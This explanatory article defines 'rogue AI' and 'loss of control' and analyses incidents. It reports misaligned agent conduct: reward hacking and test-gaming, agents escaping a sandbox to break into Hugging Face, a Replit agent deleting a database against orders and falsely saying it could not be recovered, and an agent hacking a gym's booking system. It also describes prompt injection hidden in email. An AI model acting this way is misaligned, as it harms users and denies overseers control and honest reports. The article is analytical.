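# "Rogue AI", "AI singularity" and loss of control: popular meanings and technical definitions

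## The basic terms: models, agents, goals and control

People use several terms for the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control. "Rogue AI" and "AI singularity" are common in news reports, films and everyday talk, while researchers, lawmakers and government safety institutes mostly write about "loss of control". The three terms overlap but differ in meaning, so a person can reasonably apply one of them to an event and reject another. Comparing them requires a few technical terms, most of which describe fairly ordinary things: computer programs, the way companies train them, and what people do to keep a machine doing its job.

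### Models and training

A model is a computer program that takes in an input, such as a typed question, and produces an output, such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers build a modern AI model as a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The network learns from examples, whereas programmers write most software line by line. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance. The first stage of training uses billions or trillions of pieces of text, pictures or sound, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

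Reward comes in at a later stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common and low-scoring behaviour rarer. Programs can check many answers in mathematics and programming. In the setup for coding models that *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes, the model works on a problem from a real software project. If a set of tests passes, the problem counts as solved and the model gets the reward.

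A "reward" is a number in a calculation, and the procedure does not require the model to enjoy it. The reward strengthens whatever behaviour produced it, including behaviour the developer did not intend. The result is stored in a huge number of weights that nobody can simply read, so developers learn what a model will do largely by testing it.

### Agents and the places where developers test them

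A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it run in a loop. Suppose a user asks for the cause of a software crash. The surrounding software, which engineers call scaffolding, passes the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model outputs a command, perhaps to open a file. The scaffolding runs the command and returns the file's contents as the next input. This repeats, with further commands as needed, until the model gives a final answer. The tools may include a web browser, a memory for notes, or the use of a whole computer. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they act, and people can read this "chain of thought" afterwards.

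*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of AI researchers and officials that May, includes independence in its definition of an agent as something that plans, adapts over many steps and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". Unlike a chatbot, whose wrong answers misinform whoever reads them, an agent may issue a wrong command that deletes a file before anyone has read its output. The companies that build agents also use them internally. The research organisation METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

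An agent's commands have real effects, so developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment meant to contain those effects. The idea is older than AI agents. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *Sandbox*, gives a definition from 2000 that applies to any untrusted program: the program runs in a tightly controlled setting with only the permissions it needs, usually with restricted access to files and the network. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its own sandboxes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's commands, such as edits to a slide presentation, and limit what code can run and what it can affect outside. OpenAI turns off internet access for some tasks. But its agents sometimes needed extra software, so the company let them fetch it from an internal service, and any opening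 of that kind is a possible way out of the sandbox.

Developers sometimes reduce other safeguards during tests because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. Companies commonly train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and add filters that block such requests. If a model refuses to attempt a break-in, the testers can't tell whether it would have succeeded. OpenAI runs its cybersecurity evaluations to learn what a model can do and therefore what protection it needs before release, so it switched on fewer safeguards for them than its public products have. This makes the sandbox more important, as OpenAI found in July 2026, when its agents got out of theirs and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

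### What it means for a machine to have a goal

It is hard to describe an agent's behaviour for long without saying that it "wanted" or "tried" something. Since at least the 1940s, engineers and philosophers have had a way of talking about goals without making claims about a machine's inner life. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful when an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition because signals from the target keep correcting its course. A clock does not meet it, even though people built it for a purpose and it runs in good order, because it does not work towards an end state.

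Chess programs are a better comparison for modern AI. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered how a person might predict a chess computer's next move. Tracing the physical events through the circuits would work in principle, but it would take far too long. Following the program's instructions was also impractical, because the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict that way. The一practical method is to assume that the computer aims for checkmate and expect it to make the best move for that aim. An opponent who refuses to use this method will probably lose. For Dennett, treating the computer as having a goal is a way of predicting its moves, and the predictions are the same whether the goal is called a desire or a "goal-specification".

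In the behavioural sense, a system pursues a goal if it keeps working towards one result and changes its methods when something gets in the way, whether or not it experiences anything. A chess program aims at winning in this sense because it keeps working towards checkmate, and if its opponent guards one side of the king, it attacks from the other.

Some philosophers go further. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if talk of agency is useful, perhaps even indispensable, for explaining AI systems, that is at least good evidence that they really are agents with beliefs and desires. This claim is more modest than it sounds, because the paper treats a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, and neither definition mentions feeling. Whether talk of agency is only useful or also literally true makes little difference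 to someone who just needs to describe what an AI system did.

The more serious difficulty, in practice, is working out what an AI's goal is. The rules of chess fix what counts as winning, so an observer knows the goal in advance. For animals, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, the text-trained models behind chatbots and most agents. An observer has to guess both the goal and the information the model acted on, and many pairs of guesses fit the same behaviour. A claim that an AI agent had a particular goal is therefore a hypothesis. One way to test it is to change the circumstances and see what the agent does.

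### Misalignment and reward hacking

Researchers ran this kind of test with a simple video game. They trained an agent on levels in which a coin always lay at the far end, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. Once the agent was good at this, they put the coin in random places. The agent ran and jumped as competently as before, but it went to the end of the level and ignored the coin unless it bumped into it. During training, heading for the coin and heading for the end had looked identical and earned the same score, so the researchers could not have told from the score which one the agent was doing.

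The coin agent is an example of misalignment, in which a system competently pursues something its developers or users did not want. An agent that kept falling into pits would not be misaligned in this sense, only bad at the game. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more broadly, as any tendency to use abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Under this definition, these may be the developer's, the user's or society's, which do not always agree.

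The coin problem gets worse with more capable systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) warns that good behaviour becomes an increasingly weak sign of alignment, since a system with some other objective may behave well for as long as doing so serves that objective. The paper also rates the evidence that models deliberately scheme as limited and often anecdotal.

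The coin agent learned the wrong thing from a sensible reward, but in other cases the reward itself is at fault. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company rewarded an agent for its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. It assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing its laps to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way round the track and never finished the race, its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

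Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. It is a type of misalignment (Fortune, 2026), and current models do it. Gui found that on hard programming problems, models often find the answer somewhere instead of working it out. When Gui tested models in an environment where the answer could not leak, nearly all of them still searched for it in the project's history and elsewhere on the machine. Gui interprets this as a shortcut the models learned from training environments that leaked answers, not as a sign of intelligence. That explanation fits how reward works, since training strengthens whatever earned the score. OpenAI also reports that most of the reward hacks it sees are simple shortcuts, though they have become more complex as models have become more capable.

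### What control consists of

The researchers never lost control of the boat, since they could switch the game off at any time. A system can be misaligned and still be entirely under human control, because control depends on what people can do about its behaviour.

Human control of a machine usually consists of setting its task, watching it, correcting it and stopping it. A baker using an industrial oven sets the temperature and time, watches the gauge and the crust, turns the heat down if the bread browns too fast, and switches the oven off if it starts to smoke. Formal accounts of control over AI are similar. The Singapore Consensus defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed so that it behaves as desired. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, requires developers to design the systems the Act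 classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them in operation. The detailed wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers the ability to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

Control includes bringing a system to a safe state because stopping it may not be enough. An oven is harmless soon after someone turns it off, but an agent stopped halfway through reorganising a company's database may leave a worse mess than if it had finished. Agents also make the other parts of control harder. A user may set a task in a sentence or two, without mentioning most of what they would object to. Monitoring is difficult when an agent issues commands faster than anyone can read them. Developers now use other AI systems for some of this monitoring, but the Singapore Consensus warns that human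 operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Correcting an agent may take one new instruction or require retraining the model, depending on where the fault lies.

Control also comes in degrees. A person may be able to follow a system's actions but not stop it, or the reverse. A person can have control without exercising it. For example, a baker who leaves a reliable oven alone for an hour still controls it, as long as the switch would work if the baker used it.

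In popular use, "rogue AI" means any AI that seems to act against human wishes. Sherman (2026) used the word in this sense in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, writing that two OpenAI models "had gone rogue". The "AI singularity" is a supposed point after which AI would change the world too fast for anyone to predict what comes next. Researchers and regulators prefer the term "loss of control", which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

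## What "rogue AI" means in news, fiction and business

The word "rogue" had several meanings before anyone applied it to AI. Journalists, film-makers and software companies draw on different ones, often without defining the word. No authority defines popular phrases, so the best evidence for what "rogue AI" means is how people use it.

### The dictionary senses

Merriam-Webster's *Rogue* traces the noun, which in its plainest sense means a dishonest or worthless person, to the 15th century. The adjective dates from 1835 and comes from rogue elephants. It describes something similarly isolated, dangerous or uncontrollable.

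Dictionaries differ on how a rogue elephant came to be alone. In a definition on Wordnik, an online dictionary, the animal has separated itself from its herd, while in Dictionary.com's entry *rogue elephant*, the herd has exiled it. Early uses of the phrase "go rogue" were also about elephants. Merriam-Webster quotes a circus man who used it in 1928 to describe bad character, saying that an elephant never reforms after going rogue. It also quotes a 1931 Dallas newspaper article that used the phrase about a possible injury. The writer expected an elephant to turn killer because a tusk might be growing into its cheek or jaw.

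People now use the phrase *go rogue* mostly about other people. Merriam-Webster defines it as starting to act independently or without control, in a way that is "not authorized, normal, or expected". One of its examples is a scientist in the Amazon who may have gone rogue and no longer returns her company's calls, which implies that she used to follow the company's instructions and then chose to stop. Another is Clark, a bald eagle that was supposed to fly around a stadium but instead perched on two spectators. A reader need not suppose that the eagle was rebelling against anyone.

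Other senses of "rogue" can apply to things that have never obeyed anyone or made a choice, such as waves. Gardeners call a plant a rogue if it differs from the standard for its variety, and to "rogue" a field is to pull such plants out. Wordnik also lists an adjective sense, "operating outside normal or desirable controls", that would fit a faulty lift.

"The AI agent went rogue" could therefore mean that the agent rebelled, or only that it did something outside its limits. "Went" also suggests that the agent was behaving properly and then changed, but sometimes nothing in the agent has changed. For example, the video-game agent that ran past the coin was still doing what it had done throughout training.

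### Why HAL, Colossus and Skynet turn on people

Films supply the best-known examples of machines that turn on people, and they give quite different reasons for it.

HAL 9000 is the computer that runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL predicts that a part will fail, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with it. When two of them discuss disconnecting HAL, it reads their lips, and it then kills four of the five people aboard. The film only hints at the reason. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the story with Kubrick, explains more fully in his novels that HAL was designed to process information accurately and without concealment, but its superiors had ordered it to hide the real aim of the mission from the two astronauts who were awake. HAL could not do both, and the threat of disconnection made the conflict worse.

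Colossus, in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), has no such conflict. The United States gives the computer control of its nuclear weapons to prevent war, and its designers deliberately make it tamper-proof. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines fire missiles until they get it back. Colossus then announces that it will rule the world and end war. It is still carrying out its original mission, but has gone much further than its makers wanted.

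Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, is also an American defence computer. In *Terminator 2* (1991) it becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. To preserve itself, Skynet launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

The remedies would differ as well. Consistent orders might have saved HAL's crew. The makers of Colossus needed to specify what it must not do in the name of peace, and to keep a way of switching it off. Trying to switch Skynet off triggers its attack. Only Skynet turns on people because it has become self-aware, although self-awareness is often the first thing people mention about AI in films. The stories also differ in whether people lose control for good. The surviving astronaut disconnects HAL, while the scientist who built Colossus is powerless against it when the film ends.

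In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal drew on 300 works of fiction and non-fiction to identify four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity. They hope to be free of work but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will then no longer need each other. They hope AI will give them power over others but fear that it will turn against them, which Cave and Dihal call "uprising". In each pair, the difference between the hope and the fear is largely whether humans remain in control.

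Colossus and Skynet fit the last pair closely, since both are weapons that a country builds to overpower or deter an enemy. HAL fits less well because its job is to run a ship. Two scholars devised these categories to organise a large body of stories, and another reader might divide the stories differently. Still, the categories show that the rebellious machine is one of several old fears about AI, and that writers have long connected it with the wish to use machines against other people.

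### What the press and software companies count

Writers on technology in 2026 often mention these films only to dismiss them. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026), a report on a survey of businesses for the news site TechRadar, has the subheading "Don't say Skynet". Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild*, an August 2026 article for a general audience, opens with the idea that robots are staging a rebellion, then says the reality is much less apocalyptic. NAVEX's *What would 'rogue AI' look like?*, written for readers in corporate compliance, asks them to assume that the phrase does not refer to a self-aware AI sending a killer cyborg back in time. These writers agree much less on what rogue AI is than on what it isn't.

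Tom's Guide has the narrowest definition. According to the article, safety researchers who say that an agent has gone rogue usually mean a mix of "specification gaming" and "unexpected pathing", not that it has become conscious or is disregarding human requests. Specification gaming is roughly what the previous section called reward hacking. "Unexpected pathing" is not a standard research term, but it seems to mean reaching the goal by a route nobody foresaw. The article compares this behavior to a navigation app that has to get someone to the airport as fast as possible and plots a course through a playground because nobody ruled that out.

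The comparison works well for a system with an incomplete instruction, but less well for an agent that breaks out of a sandbox, since the sandbox shows fairly clearly where its developers want it to stay. The article also attributes its definition to safety researchers in general, but the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and METR each give a different definition.

The security company Trend Micro used a far broader definition in a series of posts in 2024. It called an AI rogue if it acts against the interests of its creators, its users or humanity in general, and it named three types:

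- A "malicious" rogue is an AI that an attacker installs on someone else's computers. Trend Micro gives the example of a small language model, disguised as a system update, that reads the victim's emails and documents and sends back only the valuable parts.
- A "subverted" rogue is an existing AI system that an attacker has manipulated, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards.
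- An "accidental" rogue results from human error or the limits of the technology. An office chatbot that answers a question about careers by revealing colleagues' salaries is one of the company's examples.

Calling the malicious type "rogue" stretches the word's ordinary meaning a long way, because the spying program does exactly what the person who installed it wants. It is rogue only from the victim's point of view. Trend Micro's accidental type is a mixed group that includes HAL, Skynet and the chatbot that leaks salaries. "Accidental" is a reasonable label for HAL, whose superiors made a mistake in giving it conflicting orders, but an odd one for Skynet, which starts a nuclear war to avoid being switched off.

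Trend Micro was also inconsistent about false answers. The first post in its series lists "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence, among the results of accidental rogue AI. The next post says that hallucinations do not count as rogue AI, because they are always possible with this kind of technology.

The glossary entry *Rogue AI* from Netwrix, another security company, covers any AI system operating outside its intended scope, whatever the cause. Causes can include an attacker who changes a configuration file, an agent with too many permissions, a model that finds an unapproved path to a goal, or permissions that were each harmless until an agent combined them. Netwrix applies the term to the incidents of summer 2026 and to 698 cases in which AI systems evaded safeguards or acted deceptively. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience found those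 cases among more than 180,000 publicly shared conversations and other interactions.

NAVEX, which sells compliance software, sets a lower threshold for "rogue AI". Its rough scale of severity runs from AI that gives a company bad information, through bad decisions and models that gradually become useless, to agents that misbehave, act faster than humans can detect or prevent, or do things humans can't undo. The mildest cases don't require an agent, so a chatbot that gets a price wrong would qualify.

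The table compares how the four treat particular cases.

| Case | Tom's Guide | Trend Micro | Netwrix | NAVEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI gives a false answer | Not mentioned | Yes in one post, no in the next | Not mentioned | Yes, as the mildest case |
| A criminal's AI does what the criminal wants | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| An attacker manipulates a company's AI | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes, as something to monitor |
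| An agent oversteps because its limits are missing or too loose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent reaches its assigned goal by an unapproved route | Yes, the central case | Only as runaway use of computing resources | Yes | Yes, as a misbehaving agent |
| A machine becomes self-aware and turns on humanity | No | Only in fiction | Not mentioned | No |

All four would apply the phrase to an agent that oversteps because its limits are missing or too loose. This case requires the least motive on the machine's part and is the easiest for a company to prevent.

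The vendors' definitions show how businesses use the phrase, but they are poor evidence of how dangerous rogue AI is, because each company describes the problem in a way that suits what it sells. Netwrix sells software that watches configuration files for unauthorised changes, and it concludes that rogue AI "isn't a new category of risk" but an old configuration problem. Trend Micro, which was promoting a broad approach to AI security, called it a new risk. Netwrix also writes that none of its examples required a sophisticated exploit, although it describes the models in the OpenAI incident chaining several vulnerabilities together to escape.

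### The survey of UK firms

NAVEX asks in passing who gets to decide that an AI has gone rogue. It might be the IT department, the auditors, or a junior employee frustrated with the app. In the survey behind the September 2026 headlines, chief information officers (CIOs), the executives in charge of a company's computer systems, made that judgment.

The fullest account is The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), which covers a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers in the UK, France, Germany, the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems, sponsored the survey. In the UK, 53 percent of respondents reported the kind of incident described in the headline, compared with an average of 31 percent across the survey.

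The News International paraphrases the question without quoting it. In its version, the CIOs had seen an AI agent break company policy in ways that affected the business or its customers. This is much more ordinary than the headline suggests, and it isn't clear that the CIOs saw the word "rogue". The article also reports that 68 percent of UK CIOs would need more than 24 hours to detect a "malicious" AI, which departs further from the paraphrase, since an agent can break a policy without malice on its part or anyone else's.

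A CIO could have said yes for many reasons. A customer service agent might have promised a refund the company does not offer, or an agent might have sent a client's file to the wrong address because somebody had given it access to every folder. An outsider might have tricked an agent with instructions hidden in an email. Or an agent might have found a way around a restriction, which is closest to what most people would imagine. All of these would break company policy and affect the business, so the 53 percent may include any mixture of them.

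Many of the CIOs may not have known which of these had happened. Only 49 percent of the UK CIOs could produce an audit trail, a record of what an agent had done. Without one, a company may know that a customer received the wrong file but not how the agent came to send it. We can therefore learn more from the answers about how often executives noticed a problem than about why the agents caused it.

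The News International does not give the number of UK respondents. An even split of 685 people among eight countries would put about 86 in each. An earlier Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, described in Digitalisation World's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*, had 600 respondents, 75 of them in the UK. If the new UK group was of similar size, "over half of UK firms" means roughly 40 to 46 people. A random sample of 75 to 86 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The UK figure would still be clearly above the average of 31 percent, so the difference is probably more than chance. But stricter policies or more watchful CIOs could explain it as easily as worse-behaved agents.

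Dataiku, the survey's sponsor, also had a commercial interest in the result. In March it announced Agent Management, a product for governing AI agents across a company's different systems (Dataiku, 2026). LeMagIT's *Agent Management* (2026), published the day after the survey made the news, reported that the company was preparing to make the product generally available. This gave Dataiku a reason to ask about the problem its product addresses and to prefer a memorable name for it, though it does not make the figures false.

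Other surveys from the same autumn show how much the figures depend on the wording. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey by the analyst firm EMA, which asked about agents acting beyond their intended scope. In October, *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* (Kelly, 2026) reported a still higher figure for the past year, and a warning from the software company ServiceNow that more such incidents would come. The surveys covered different groups of companies, so 53, 65 and 88 percent are not evidence of a rising trend. An agent can act outside its scope without affecting a customer, and a "security incident" may include an attack on an agent that had done nothing unusual. The narrowest of the three descriptions, a policy breach with consequences, has the lowest figure, as one would expect if the companies had had similar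 experiences.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Readers of these headlines have to imagine the AI for themselves, and until recently there was little evidence of what they might imagine. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, and let them answer in their own words. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Robots and science fiction were named by 8 percent, some of whom mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001*. Another 7 percent named AI images and videos, and 6 percent named generative AI or language models.

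Most Americans do not now think first of killer robots when they think of AI, and they may never have done so. This is understandable, given how familiar the technology has become. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2026, and 36 percent now say they interact with it at least several times a day.

The finding is limited evidence about "rogue AI". Pew asked about AI in general, and adding the word "rogue" may well make some people think of Skynet instead of ChatGPT. People who name a chatbot first may also have seen the films. And the survey covered Americans, whereas the September headlines were about British firms.

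Even so, AI agents are not among the categories that at least 3 percent of people named, although nearly all business uses of "rogue AI" are about agents. Someone who pictures a chatbot may wonder how it could do any damage beyond saying something false or offensive, while someone who pictures the Terminator will imagine a hostile machine with a body. Neither picture includes a program that has access to a company's files and carries out a long series of commands, most of which nobody reads.

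### Where the popular uses agree and disagree

In most of these uses, someone expected the AI to behave a certain way, whether they wrote that down as a policy or took it for granted, and the AI did something else. In most cases it also took an action, such as deleting a file or launching a missile, though NAVEX also counts bad information. The label describes the result and not the cause, so an agent can be called "rogue" whether an attacker interfered with it or someone gave it a badly chosen permission. The word always expresses disapproval, and users who are pleased when an agent finds an unexpected route to a goal call it resourceful instead.

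The uses disagree about almost everything else:

- **Mind and choice.** Skynet decides to attack, while Tom's Guide says explicitly that an agent can go rogue without consciousness. The dictionaries allow both.
- **Whose wishes count.** For Netwrix, they are those of the people operating the system. Trend Micro adds users and humanity in general, so that an AI can be rogue while obeying its owner.
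- **Harm.** The Dataiku survey, as The News International paraphrases it, counted only breaches that affected the business or its customers. Under Netwrix's definition, an agent that steps outside its scope and does no damage is already rogue.
- **False answers.** NAVEX counts them, and Trend Micro has taken both positions.
- **Whether anyone can stop it.** Nobody can stop Colossus, and the top of NAVEX's scale has agents acting too fast for people to prevent. But none of the four press and vendor definitions makes this a requirement. An agent that breaks a rule at nine o'clock and that an employee switches off at five past has still gone rogue in the sense that most businesses use.

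## Three causes behind one label: malfunction, misuse and pursuit of a goal

An employee who switches off a rogue agent still has to work out why it broke a rule, and the word "rogue" is little help. One Tom's Hardware headline, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, uses both "rogue" and "accidentally" for the same deletion.

Most events that people describe this way have one of three causes. In a malfunction, a system fails to do what its makers designed it to do or its users told it to do, and nobody intends harm. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In harmful goal pursuit, a system works competently towards a goal but does damage along the way because nothing stopped it from using damaging means. The fault lies in a different place in each case, so a fix must address the actual cause to solve the problem.

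### One deleted database

Suppose a bicycle hire company uses an AI agent to maintain its booking software. The agent deletes the customer database, and the local paper runs the headline "Rogue AI wipes bike firm's records". In the popular sense of "rogue", the headline would be fair whether the cause was a malfunction, misuse or the agent's pursuit of a goal.

A coding error may have caused the deletion. On Monday evening a manager asked the agent to clear out the practice copy of the database, which staff use to test changes. A programmer had mistyped a setting in the scaffolding, the software that carries out the agent's commands, so the agent's correct command went to the live database and deleted the data there. Nobody wanted this, and the manager's request was sensible. Responsibility lies with whoever wrote and approved the setting, at the bicycle company or its software supplier.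 The remedy is to correct the setting and add a check that would catch the same mistake, after which the manager can safely repeat the request. Retraining the model would not help, because the model made no error.

Alternatively, an outsider may have caused the deletion. The agent reads customers' emails so that it can update their bookings. One email looked like a complaint about a flat tyre but also contained an instruction for the agent to erase the records, which it followed. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the company's instructions from those a stranger has put in an email. In this case the outsider intended harm and deserves most of the blame, but the company had let an agent that reads strangers' emails delete its most valuable data. Searching the code for a typing mistake would find nothing,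 and blocking the sender would help only until the next attacker used another address. Requiring an employee's approval before the agent deletes anything would be a more lasting remedy.

The deletion could also have happened without a typing mistake or an attacker. In this version, the company had an automatic test that failed if any customer record lacked a phone number, and the manager asked the agent to get the test to pass. The agent tried to delete the several hundred records without a number, but the database blocked the deletion because unpaid bookings depended on them. The agent then deleted the whole database, and the test passed because there were no longer any records without phone numbers.

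In this version every part worked. The agent met an obstacle and found a way around it. The manager wanted complete records but had asked for a passing test, and the agent's training had rewarded passing tests. Responsibility is harder to assign in this case. The manager relied on a poor test, the company gave the agent the power to delete live data, and the model's developer trained it in a way that reinforced taking shortcuts. Rewriting the test would prevent this shortcut, but the agent might pass the new test by inventing phone numbers. Only the developer can change the training, so the company's main remedy is to limit what the agent can do.

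A recent backup would have rescued the company in every version, and an agent without permission to delete live data could not have done the damage. These measures work even if nobody knows the cause, which is a good reason to take them first. But they don't stop the same fault from causing some other kind of harm. To prevent that, the company has to find out what happened, and a record of the agent's inputs and commands would usually be enough. Depending on the cause, it would contain a correct command that reached the wrong database, a strange email shortly before the deletion, or a string of failed attempts to pass the test. About half of the UK executives in the Dataiku survey could not produce such a record.

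### News stories about rogue AI

Real cases are harder to classify than the bicycle company's. In 2017, many news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented their own language. Researchers were training the bots to bargain over books, hats and balls, which each bot valued differently. The bots first learned from thousands of negotiations between people in English, then practised with each other for a reward based on the value of the items each one obtained. The reward did not favour good English, and the bots' messages drifted into repetitive strings of words no human negotiator would use. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the language readable.

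This was a gap in the reward, much like the one in the CoastRunners boat race, and it did no harm. One could also call it a malfunction, since the bots failed to do what their designers wanted. But the bots only exchanged offers about hats, and the researchers could change them at any time.

The rogue US Air Force drone reported in 2023 never existed. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing for the Air Force, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator could veto each strike. In Hamilton's account, the vetoes kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets around the world reported this as a test. Hamilton then told the society that he had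 misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. He said the story was a thought experiment, though he considered the outcome plausible.

The story describes goal pursuit clearly, because the drone changes its method as soon as its trainers block the old one. It is evidence only of what an officer thought could happen. The CoastRunners agent is less dramatic but better evidence of what an AI system has done, because OpenAI actually trained it.

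In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database that held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, was using the agent to build an app and had told it to make no more changes for the time being. When he asked why it had deleted the database, the agent replied that it had panicked. It also wrongly told him that he could not recover the data.

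Malfunction fits best, because the agent did not follow a clear instruction, no outsider interfered, and the deletion served no obvious goal. The agent's reply about panic is weak evidence of the cause. A language model produces an answer about its own conduct in the same way as any other text, and the answer may have little to do with what led to the command. The same applies to the explanation in the Tom's Hardware headline, where the agent blamed its own "carelessness" for the loss of the professor's files. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, an ordinary engineering fix that it might also have made if a junior employee had caused the loss.

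People can agree about what an agent did and still disagree about who is responsible. In April 2026 an agent erased three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others. Many people online blamed Crane, as Baba Aissa reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault", 2026). Both sides may be partly right, since a vendor can sell an agent that deletes data too readily and a customer can give it too much access.

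The Australian gym case is closer to goal pursuit. Andrew Bird, in Melbourne, had an assistant book popular pilates classes for him. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into an agent. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a security flaw and booked him into classes months beyond the system's normal limit. Bird then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The assistant discovered that one member could cancel another's reservation and removed a stranger from the list. Axios finds the same pattern in dozens of breaches, with people choosing the goal and agents working out their own ways to reach it.

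Others classified the case differently. In *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, Bonk (2026) described it as the latest story of an agent going rogue. *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classes the event as misuse. The monitor's entries do not represent the OECD's official views. Bird said the bot "was not malicious. It was helpful," as quoted in OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*.

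Misuse seems the wrong label, because Bird wanted a place in a class and had not asked the agent to harm anyone. According to the AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page, the agent removed the stranger while testing whether it could cancel other people's reservations. If that is right, the removal was a careless experiment and not a step towards getting Bird into the class, which would make it more like a malfunction than pursuit of a goal. The agent could not restore the stranger's place afterwards.

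The database lists Bird as the person who deployed the agent. It lists Anthropic, which made the underlying Claude model, and Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, as developers. The supplier of the booking software also bears some responsibility, since its system let members cancel each other's places. Fixing that flaw would protect the gym's members from dishonest people as well as overzealous agents.

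OpenClaw was also involved in an attack on an Asian government, but in that case people intended the harm. In August 2026 the Israeli company Dream reported that a team of AI agents had broken into the government's systems, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. According to Dream's figures in ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), the agents mapped 21 government systems, got into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records over four days in July. Dream declined to share its data with the news agency Reuters, so the company is the only source for these figures. The attack itself is less doubtful, because Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies that month, as Focus Taiwan reported in *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026).

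ChinaTechNews cites experts who believe that this was the first known "fully autonomous" attack on government agencies, but the ministry said that hackers combined manual work with agents. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) quotes security researcher Cris Thomas, who also said that "there's still a human in there somewhere", because somebody had to choose the target and set the objective.

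These accounts differ less than they seem to. The agents seem to have done much of the work themselves, including planning later stages of the attack, but they did it for the people who had started them. That makes it misuse, however little those people did afterwards, because an agent can be highly autonomous and still do what somebody wants. The remedies are therefore mostly the same as for any hostile intruder. Taiwan, for example, issued protective guidelines and stepped up its monitoring. A company that sells access to a model can also close an attacker's account, but it can't do this when attackers run open-source software on their own machines.

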